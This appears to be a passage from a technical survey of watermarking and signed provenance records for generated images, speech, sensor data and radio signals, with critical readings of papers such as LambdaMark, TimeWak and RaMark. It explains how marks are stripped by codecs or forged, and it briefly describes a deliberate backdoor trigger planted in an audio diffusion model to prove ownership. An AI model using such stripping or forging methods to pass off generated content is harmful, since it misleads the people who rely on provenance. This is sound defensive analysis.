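X and Y are the compressed pictures, each with d values. The adjudicator then makes thousands of other pictures from the same prompt with random seeds, to estimate how often a similarity this high would occur by chance. The suggested limit on this probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. A forger who tried a billion seeds would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

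Nobody can generate a quadrillion pictures to test such a limit, so the adjudicator generates about 8,300 and fits a curve to their scores. Lee and colleagues checked the curve at a probability of about one in 131,000. For one of the 100 prompts, the best estimate of a forger's chances was too low by a factor of nearly four. The upper confidence limit, which the adjudicator uses to decide the case, overestimated those chances for every prompt, which is the safer error. The adjudicator assumes that this still holds at one in a quadrillion.

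The tests covered two versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 prompts for each combination of distortion and limit. The method rejected one valid claim, after very strong compression, and accepted no false ones. Regeneration never broke the link, because the comparison uses the whole picture and there is no separate mark to remove. The results for slightly rotated or cropped pictures rest on the assumption that the adjudicator knew exactly how to realign them.

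The method protects an author from rivals who claim the same picture, which is a narrower problem than forgery in general. Since identifiers are public, anybody could generate an offensive picture with someone else's identifier. A match should therefore count only when the named author claims the picture. The method also can't help a viewer who finds a picture that nobody has claimed.

### How a signed record works

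A signed record is more general because it can describe a photograph, a sound recording or a generated picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or generator that follows it makes the record as follows:

1. It writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file. These may include the date, the device or program, the edits, and whether a model generated the content.
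2. It calculates a hash of the content. This is a short number that changes completely if anybody changes even one pixel.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms who owns the matching public key.

To check the file, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority. If someone edits the file with software that supports the standard, the software can add a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so that together they record the file's history.

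A valid signed record proves that the holder of a certain key signed the statements in it and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statements are true. For example, if a photographer points a signing camera at a high-quality screen showing a generated picture, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph.

A compromised device is worse, because an attacker who extracts a camera's private key can sign any file as a photograph, and the signature will be valid. Mistakes in the device's software can have the same effect without a stolen key. In 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function would sign an image from a camera that did not sign its images. Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates. Revoking a key warns people not to trust it, but also casts doubt on honest photographs signed with it. An independent time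 stamp can help by showing which signatures are older than the theft, if somebody knows when the theft happened.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

The record is normally metadata, extra information stored with the file, and Zhou and colleagues point out that converting the format or making small edits can easily remove it. A screenshot also lacks the record. Nobody has to forge anything, and the resulting file looks just like one that never had a record.

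Suppose that 10% of genuine photographs and half of generated pictures start with a record, and that websites strip nine out of ten of these records. Only 1% of the photographs and 5% of the generated pictures will still have one. Since the other 99% and 95% have none, a missing record raises the odds that a picture is genuine by only about 4%. If almost every camera signed its pictures and no website removed the records, a missing record would be much stronger evidence.

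Unlike a missing record, a record whose hash doesn't match the file shows that the file changed after the last signature. The cause could be a malicious edit or a website that shrank the picture.

Standards combine signed records with watermarks because the two fail in different ways. A watermark can survive the loss of metadata and can carry a short identifier that links to a copy of the full record in a database. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, and forgers can't imitate its signature without the key.

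But this combination is still vulnerable to watermark forgery. If an attacker copies the mark from one of Alice's pictures to an offensive fake, the database will return Alice's real record, with a valid signature. Before linking a picture to that record, the checker has to compare it with a stored copy or description of Alice's original. A hash won't work for this comparison because it would also fail to match an honest copy that a website had compressed.

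A signed record and a watermark can also contradict each other. A picture may have a valid record that a camera took it and a watermark indicating that a model generated it. Someone may have forged the watermark or signed a generated picture. The conflict can also arise without an attack, if a photographer retouches a real photograph with a generator that adds its watermark to the result.

### Who uses these methods, and who has to?

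OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its generated images in 2024, and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to mark videos from its Cosmos models with Google's SynthID watermark. A shared watermark lets one detector check content from several companies, but it also makes forgery more damaging, because one successful method could discredit pictures from all of them.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The original starting date was 2 August 2026, but a later amendment gave systems already on the market a few months longer.

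The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Commission organised a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would use several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

Article 50 also covers free and open-source systems, which are exempt from many of the Act's other rules, so a company that publishes an image generator must mark its output even if it gives the system away. The duty is hard to enforce because users can switch off the marking step, as they could with Stable Diffusion, or retrain the part of the model that adds the mark. The duty falls on the provider, and criminals who modify a downloaded model are unlikely to comply with it.

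Signals that only machines read seem to fall outside the marking rule in Article 50. A generated voice message is audio even when it travels over a radio link, so its provider has to mark it. But I/Q samples, channel measurements and power-meter readings are not obviously audio, images, video or text. A company could sell a generator of synthetic radio channels without any clear duty to mark the output, even if another company later trained a receiver on that output.

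## Can generated speech, sensor data and radio signals be marked?

Most of the evidence on watermarks comes from images. The basic methods should carry over, because speech, sensor readings and radio samples are also lists of numbers that a diffusion model can make from noise. But these signals change in different ways from images after they are generated. People compress speech and play it through loudspeakers, analysts cut and rescale sensor readings, and radio signals travel across a room.

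### Speech after compression

Most speech watermarks are added post-hoc by a neural network, as a pattern too faint to hear. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, on 40,000 clips of up to five seconds. The detectors made almost no mistakes on untouched clips and coped with echoes, filtering and changes of speed. They did badly after Opus, a codec (a method of compressing and rebuilding sound) that many internet calls use, and after the neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream. All three codecs removed the marks but left the speech sounding good.

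A neural codec compresses speech into a short code with one network and reconstructs it with another. The codec is trained to produce speech that sounds right, which does little to make it preserve an inaudible watermark. This is much like regenerating an image, except that codecs regenerate speech as part of ordinary use.

The marks in this test were also only 16 bits long. Timbre's detector accepted a clip if at least 13 bits matched, which happens by chance about 1% of the time if the bits behave like coin flips. Requiring all 16 to match would still give about 15,000 false alarms in a billion unmarked clips. Liu and colleagues found that AudioSeal's robustness to some attacks differed between male and female voices and between languages, so errors could be more common for some speakers.

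*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of attack, and none survived them all. A slight change of pitch reduced accuracy to below 60% of bits for every watermark, where guessing gives 50%, while sound quality stayed high. The Timbre watermark withstood all the other digital edits.

They also played marked clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre still gave readable bits. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most of the marks were below 60%. The test used only five clips per watermark, but the drop is too large to be due to chance, and changing the microphone or loudspeaker at half a metre made little difference. Recording a speaker with a phone could therefore remove most of these marks, even unintentionally.

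It is harder to judge whether marks survive telephone calls. Opus is an internet codec, and results for it may not hold on an ordinary phone line, which traditionally discards sound above about 3,400 hertz. The closest evidence comes from low-pass filters, which also remove high frequencies, but studies of them disagree. Liu and colleagues found that the filters did little harm to the three marks they tested. Wen and colleagues found that filters damaged most marks but spared AudioSeal and Timbre. *P2Mark* (2025) reports poor results for both AudioSeal and WavMark. The filters probably differed in strength, so a bank that wants to check callers would have to test its own lines.

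Newer watermarks survive codecs better because their designers planned for compression. *StreamMark* (2026) reports more than 99.89% of the message correct after Opus, and 87.26% after MP3 compression to a very low 8 kilobits per second. *VocBulwark* (2026), which puts the mark into the network that produces the final sound, reports 99.69% after Opus and an average of 95.14% after a range of neural codecs other than EnCodec, compared with 57% to 79% for three older methods.

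According to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), neural codecs rebuild sound in different ways, and watermarks trained to survive one can fail on another. Training with two efficient codecs together, Mimi and SNAC, gave better protection against unfamiliar ones. Training a mark to survive such distortions can lower the sound quality, and Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, use error correction, among other methods, to recover it. They point out that denoisers, which are routine in speech processing, also defeat existing post-hoc marks.

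### LambdaMark

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, don't add a pattern to the sound itself. A pretrained network first turns the recording into a sequence of 768-number descriptions, 25 for each second, which capture things like the words, the rhythm and the tone of voice. LambdaMark converts a 32-bit message into one direction f in that space and shifts every description z along it:

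marked z = z + α · (average length of the descriptions) · f

The number α keeps the shift small. A second pretrained network turns the shifted descriptions back into sound. To read the mark, the detector computes the descriptions again and averages them over time. The shift remains because it is constant, while the speech varies and partly averages out.

The table shows the share of marked clips each detector found among 100 clips of read English. The last column gives the share of LambdaMark's bits that were decoded correctly.

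| Treatment | AudioSeal | WavMark | LambdaMark | LambdaMark's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Noise with 1% of the speech's power | 4% | 1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| MP3, OGG and Opus | 2% | 25% | 75% | 84.9% |
| EnCodec | 13% | 0% | 70% | 53.8% |
| Attack by repeated small changes | 23% | 4% | 91% | 94.1% |
| Attack trained on pairs of marked and original clips | 0% | 29% | 97% | 86.0% |

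LambdaMark is clearly the strongest of the three, but it still missed a quarter or more of the marked clips after they passed through the codecs. After EnCodec, the detector often detected the mark, but the message it recovered was close to random. The paper's headline accuracy of 99.92% is an average over undistorted clips and 11 common distortions, and it excludes the codec results.

The figures for the older marks look too low. AudioSeal's detector read only 52% of its bits correctly on unaltered clips in this study, whereas Wen and colleagues found that all nine of their watermarks worked well before any attack. Li and colleagues may have set up AudioSeal's message wrongly. Fewer than 1% of WavMark's bits came out right, probably because WavMark returns no message unless it first finds a known marker pattern, and the study counted a missing message as zero bits correct. Li and colleagues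 instead conclude that noise flips the bits.

The false-alarm rate also needs a test on more clips. LambdaMark raised no false alarms on 100 unmarked, undistorted clips, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

LambdaMark synthesises the whole recording again instead of adding a faint pattern to the original. Speech recognition software produced nearly the same transcripts afterwards, and an automatic score rated the sound as natural. But a genuine interview marked this way no longer contains the original sound, which could matter in court.

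### Marks that a copied voice inherits

The main reason for marking a voice this deeply is to protect people from having their voices cloned. Suppose an actor publishes marked recordings and someone trains a speech generator on them without permission. If the generator learns the mark along with the voice, its output will contain the mark too. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three generators on 2,500 marked clips and made 100 new clips with each. The detector found the mark in 99% of the clips from YourTTS, which clones voices, and in all of those from SemanticVocoder, the model that LambdaMark uses to produce its sound. For AudioLDM2, a diffusion model, it found the mark in 89% of clips when they retrained the whole denoising network and in 69% when they used a method that changes far fewer weights. When they fine-tuned AudioLDM2 on only 100 marked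 clips, the detector found the mark in 59% of its output.

The mark carried over less well to Spark-TTS, which builds speech from a fixed vocabulary of sound codes called tokens. Even with a stronger mark, only 74% of the bits were correct. Other methods mark the choice of tokens directly. For CosyVoice3, which also uses tokens, *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion that an unmarked clip would score as high as a typical marked one. *MARC* (2026) hides a whole message in the tokens. These methods work only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, and the actor in the example does not need anyone's cooperation.

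"Watermark" can also mean a harmless backdoor planted in the model itself, as in *Invisible Watermarking for Audio Generation Diffusion Models* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023). When the owner blends a trigger, such as very low-pitched sound, into the starting noise, the model generates a chosen spoken word. This can show who owns a stolen model, but it does not mark the model's ordinary output.

### TimeWak, for sensor readings

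A multivariate time series records several quantities over time, such as a house's temperature and electricity use. *TimeWak* (Soi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first watermark added during generation for diffusion models that produce such data.

Image watermarking methods run into two problems with time series. First, many time-series generators work directly on the readings instead of a compressed version, and inversion recovers the starting noise much better for some quantities than for others. Second, readings close together in time are related, and a watermark that ignores this can spoil the data. When Soi and colleagues applied Gaussian Shading, an image method that repeats message bits, to a generator of share prices, the distance between the generated and real data rose from 0.26 to 8.80. With TimeWak, the distance was 0.28.

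Like Gaussian Shading, TimeWak uses a bit to choose the sign of each number in the starting noise. The difference is in how it chooses the bits:

1. It divides the series into short intervals and draws random bits for the first moment of each, one for every quantity.
2. For each later moment in the interval, it takes the previous moment's bits and rearranges them in an order set by a secret key. Soi and colleagues call this chained hashing.
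3. It shuffles each quantity's bits over time, also with the key, so that the pattern doesn't visibly repeat.

Suppose there are three quantities and the key moves every bit one place to the right. If the first bits are 1, 0, 0, the next are 0, 1, 0. A detector with the key inverts the series, undoes the shuffle and checks whether each moment's bits are the rearranged bits of the moment before. It doesn't need the first bits, so every series can start differently.

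The drawback is that each check compares two recovered bits, either of which may be wrong. If inversion gets 10% of the bits wrong at random, a check succeeds when both bits are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

With 20% wrong, only 68% of the checks succeed, against 50% for unmarked data.

TimeWak therefore uses a more accurate kind of inversion. Its sampler calculates each state from the two before it, in a way that also works backwards: anyone who knows two neighbouring states can calculate the next one exactly. The detector has only the finished series, x_0, and is missing its neighbour x_1, so it uses x_0 in place of x_1. Soi and colleagues prove that the final error is at most

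initial error × (a growth factor for each remaining step)

The paper calls this "ε-exact", but the limit on the error may be very loose. If every factor were 1.05, the error could grow about 130-fold in 100 steps. The evidence that inversion is accurate enough comes from the experiments.

The datasets covered share prices, electricity transformers, simulated physical motion, household energy use and brain scans. The table gives the detector's scores for series of 64 time steps, measured in standard deviations from unmarked data.

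| Data | Unedited | Shifted by 30% | 30% replaced by random values | 5% blanked out | 30% blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 395 | 371 | 84 | 78 | 10 |
| Transformers | 236 | 208 | 28 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Simulated motion | 56 | 52 | 10 | 49 | 1.9 |
| Household energy | 268 | 192 | 34 | 4.9 | 16 |
| Brain scans | 596 | 602 | 189 | 460 | 113 |

The scores are so high because they combine evidence from many series, and they don't measure how certain a detector can be about a single series. In a separate test that better measures this, the detector needed at most two unedited series to find the mark every time, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

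Blanking out part of the data damages the mark most, and for two of the datasets the mark was barely detectable or lost even with the combined evidence. Missing stretches are common in real sensor records, so this weakness matters more than it would for pictures. Tree-Ring's scores rose after the same treatment, from 0.4 to 77 for share prices. Soi and colleagues attribute the rise to its pattern of waves, but removing data is unlikely to make a mark easier to detect. Tree-Ring's detector may instead be responding to the blank area, and running it on unmarked data with parts blanked out would test this.

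TimeWak also doesn't work on a live stream one reading at a time. An operator can divide the stream into fixed windows and mark each one separately, but a detector then has to wait for a full window. With one reading an hour, as in the simulated power grid with 300 junctions, a window of 64 readings takes more than two and a half days to fill.

### RaMark and the retrained copy

A company that sells generated data faces the same problem as the actor. A customer could train a new generator on the data and sell its unmarked output. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a relationship between columns of a table as the watermark, so a model that copies the table's statistics should copy the mark as well.

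The secret key defines two weighted sums of the columns, u and v. During generation, the diffusion model gets a small push at every denoising step to make each row agree more closely with

v = sin(2πω · u)

where ω is a secret frequency. At ω = 1, rows with u near 0.25 tend to have a high v, and rows with u near 0.75 a low one. The wave is too faint to see in a single row. The detector sorts the rows by u, averages v over narrow ranges, and measures how strongly the averages rise and fall at the secret frequency.

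Che and colleagues tested this on two public tables, one from particle physics and one of house prices. They simulated 100,000 owners with different keys and allowed the mark to lower the accuracy of models trained on the data by at most one percentage point. When the thief retrained with a diffusion model, the detector still ranked a marked table above an unmarked one 98% to 100% of the time. With a GAN or a VAE, it did so about 80% of the time. Seven older watermarks scored between 50% and 60%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

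Che and colleagues argue that a thief can't remove the mark without spoiling the data. The GAN and the VAE did make worse copies. On the physics table, the score of a classifier trained on the data fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with the GAN and 0.61 with the VAE. But some buyers would accept that loss, and a detector that ranks tables correctly 80% of the time is too weak to support an accusation of theft. The proof doesn't establish the claim either, because its limit on how far the wave can change includes terms that stay above zero even for a perfect copy.

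RaMark also adds a relationship that the real data doesn't have. This may do no harm in a table of house prices, but meter readings from a power grid have to satisfy the grid's equations, and an added wave that violated them could trigger the alarm that detects false data. Che and colleagues mention sensor data as a possible use but did not test any.

### A tag inside a radio signal

A transmitter can mark its signal by adding a much weaker one that carries a tag. It calculates the tag from the message and a secret key, as in ordinary cryptographic authentication. The receiver decodes the message, subtracts the signal that should have carried it, and compares what remains with the expected tag.

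Suppose each sample is a single real number, the signal has a power of 1, and the tag has a power of 0.01. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the noise has a power of 0.1. After the subtraction, the tag-to-noise ratio is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. That is far too little to see in any one sample, but the receiver can multiply every sample by the expected tag and add up the results. For N samples, the totals with and without the tag are

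separation = √(N · 0.1)

standard deviations apart. With 250 samples this is √25 = 5. If the receiver sets its limit halfway, it wrongly accepts about 0.6% of untagged signals and misses about 0.6% of tagged ones. A thousand samples would give a separation of 10.

Without the subtraction, the signal itself would act as noise, and 250 samples would give a separation of only about 1.5. In a receiver that has no information about the tag, the tag acts as a little extra noise and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to about 9.6 decibels.

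Fading makes the tag harder to detect. If the signal arrives with a tenth of its usual power and the noise stays the same, the separation falls to 1.6, and the receiver needs 2,500 samples to bring it back to 5. The receiver also has to know the channel to subtract the signal properly. A 10% error in the estimated strength leaves a remnant as powerful as the tag. This hardly matters in the example, because the noise is ten times as powerful as the remnant, but on a channel with very little noise the remnant would be the main disturbance.

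As with any keyed tag, the calculation must include a counter or a number used only once to prevent replay, and anyone who steals the key can tag anything. The tag also doesn't prove how the content was made, because a device with a valid key can transmit a generated signal and tag it correctly.

*Secrets in Preamble* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hidden data a real signal can carry. Each Wi-Fi packet opens with ten copies of a short pattern, which receivers use to detect the packet. A neural network distorts all ten copies in the same way, so that the repetition survives, and a second network reads the hidden bits from the distortion. In indoor and outdoor tests with software radios, the system reliably carried 46 hidden bits per packet, compared with two for an earlier system, although the networks had trained only in simulation. The hidden bits could hold a short keyed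 tag, but the scheme relies on keeping both networks secret.

Pan and colleagues point out that hiding data in a radio signal is harder than hiding it in a picture. The marked signal still has to work as a signal, and the mark has to survive the channel, whereas a marked picture only has to look right and its file can arrive unchanged.

### Generated radio data

Marking a transmission is different from marking a file of generated radio data, which may never be transmitted. A company that sells synthetic channel state information (CSI) or I/Q samples would need to mark the files. TimeWak, RaMark and the audio watermarks were not tested on such data, and Pan and colleagues mark real transmissions.

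TimeWak is the most natural starting point for marking CSI, which is also a multivariate time series. But its mark would have to survive routine processing of radio data. Many engineers keep only the strength of each measurement and discard the phase, which removes half the numbers. They also resample, rescale and filter the data. A generator such as RF-Diffusion, which blurs the signal as well as adding noise, would also need its own inversion method. A simple post-hoc mark might be easier to build, but anyone with the generator's code could leave it out.

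### When the receiver redraws the message

Semantic communication could remove a mark without any attack. *Semantic-Aware Power Allocation for Generative Semantic Communications with Foundation Models* (Xu, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the sender reduces a picture to a short text prompt and an edge map. The receiver uses Stable Diffusion to generate a new picture from them. At the published rate of about 0.028 bits per pixel, a picture of 768 by 512 pixels takes up about 1.4 kilobytes.

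A faint pattern in the original pixels probably would not carry over into a prompt or an edge map. A mark in the starting noise affects the layout of the scene, so the edges might preserve a trace of it. These are inferences from the system's design, since Xu and colleagues did not test any watermark, but the results for neural codecs are consistent with them. Semantic systems that transmit richer features might keep more of the mark.

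The receiver's generator could also add a new watermark to the redrawn picture. A genuine photograph would then be marked as model-made, which is correct for the pixels but would wrongly suggest that the event was made up. A signed record containing a hash of the original pixels wouldn't match the new ones either.

The sender could transmit the source's identity separately. A 512-bit signature covering the prompt and the edge map would add about 5% to the data in this example. The receiver could use it to check that both came from a known sender, but not to verify the details that the receiver's model filled in.

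### Tracing a generator or catching an attacker

Watermarks can help trace data from people who cooperate. If a company marks all its synthetic CSI, a laboratory can keep that data out of its test set, and a developer can identify which supplier's recordings went into a faulty model. Nobody in these cases has a strong reason to remove the mark, so it only has to survive ordinary handling.

An attacker can use a generator that adds no mark. Liu and colleagues mention the scammer who used a synthetic voice to impersonate President Biden in automated calls before a New Hampshire primary. A watermark would have helped only if the scammer's software had added one and it had survived the phone network. Someone who forges a radar echo or a meter reading also has little reason to mark it. Radioactive marks are a partial exception, because an attacker who trains on marked data may pass on the mark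 unknowingly.

The alternative is to look for signs that speech is synthetic. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, identifies two basic problems: detectors have trouble with speech from kinds of generators they have not encountered, and every detector labels some genuine speech as fake. If a bank receives 100,000 genuine calls a day and its detector labels 1% of them as fake, the bank will challenge 1,000 honest customers daily. King adds that sound alone is harder to judge than video with sound, where a detector can also look for mismatches between picture and sound.

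The other approach is to authenticate the real source, so that a recording without proof of origin gets no special trust. A bank can ask for a second proof of identity however convincing the voice is, and a meter can sign its readings. For radio recordings, a signature on the samples alone would not be enough. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks*, explain that investigators also need to know the receiver's settings, calibration, clock and location, because the receiver's own distortion can be stronger than the transmitter's fingerprint. Temperature also matters. In one study they cite, a classifier trained on signals recorded at room temperature became much less accurate between −40 and 80 degrees Celsius.

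If the receiver signs these details together with the samples, another examiner can repeat the analysis and compare it with recordings from other receivers nearby. A forger without the receiver's key could not produce the signature, even with a good generator. If the forger had stolen that key, the forged recording would still conflict with those from the other receivers.
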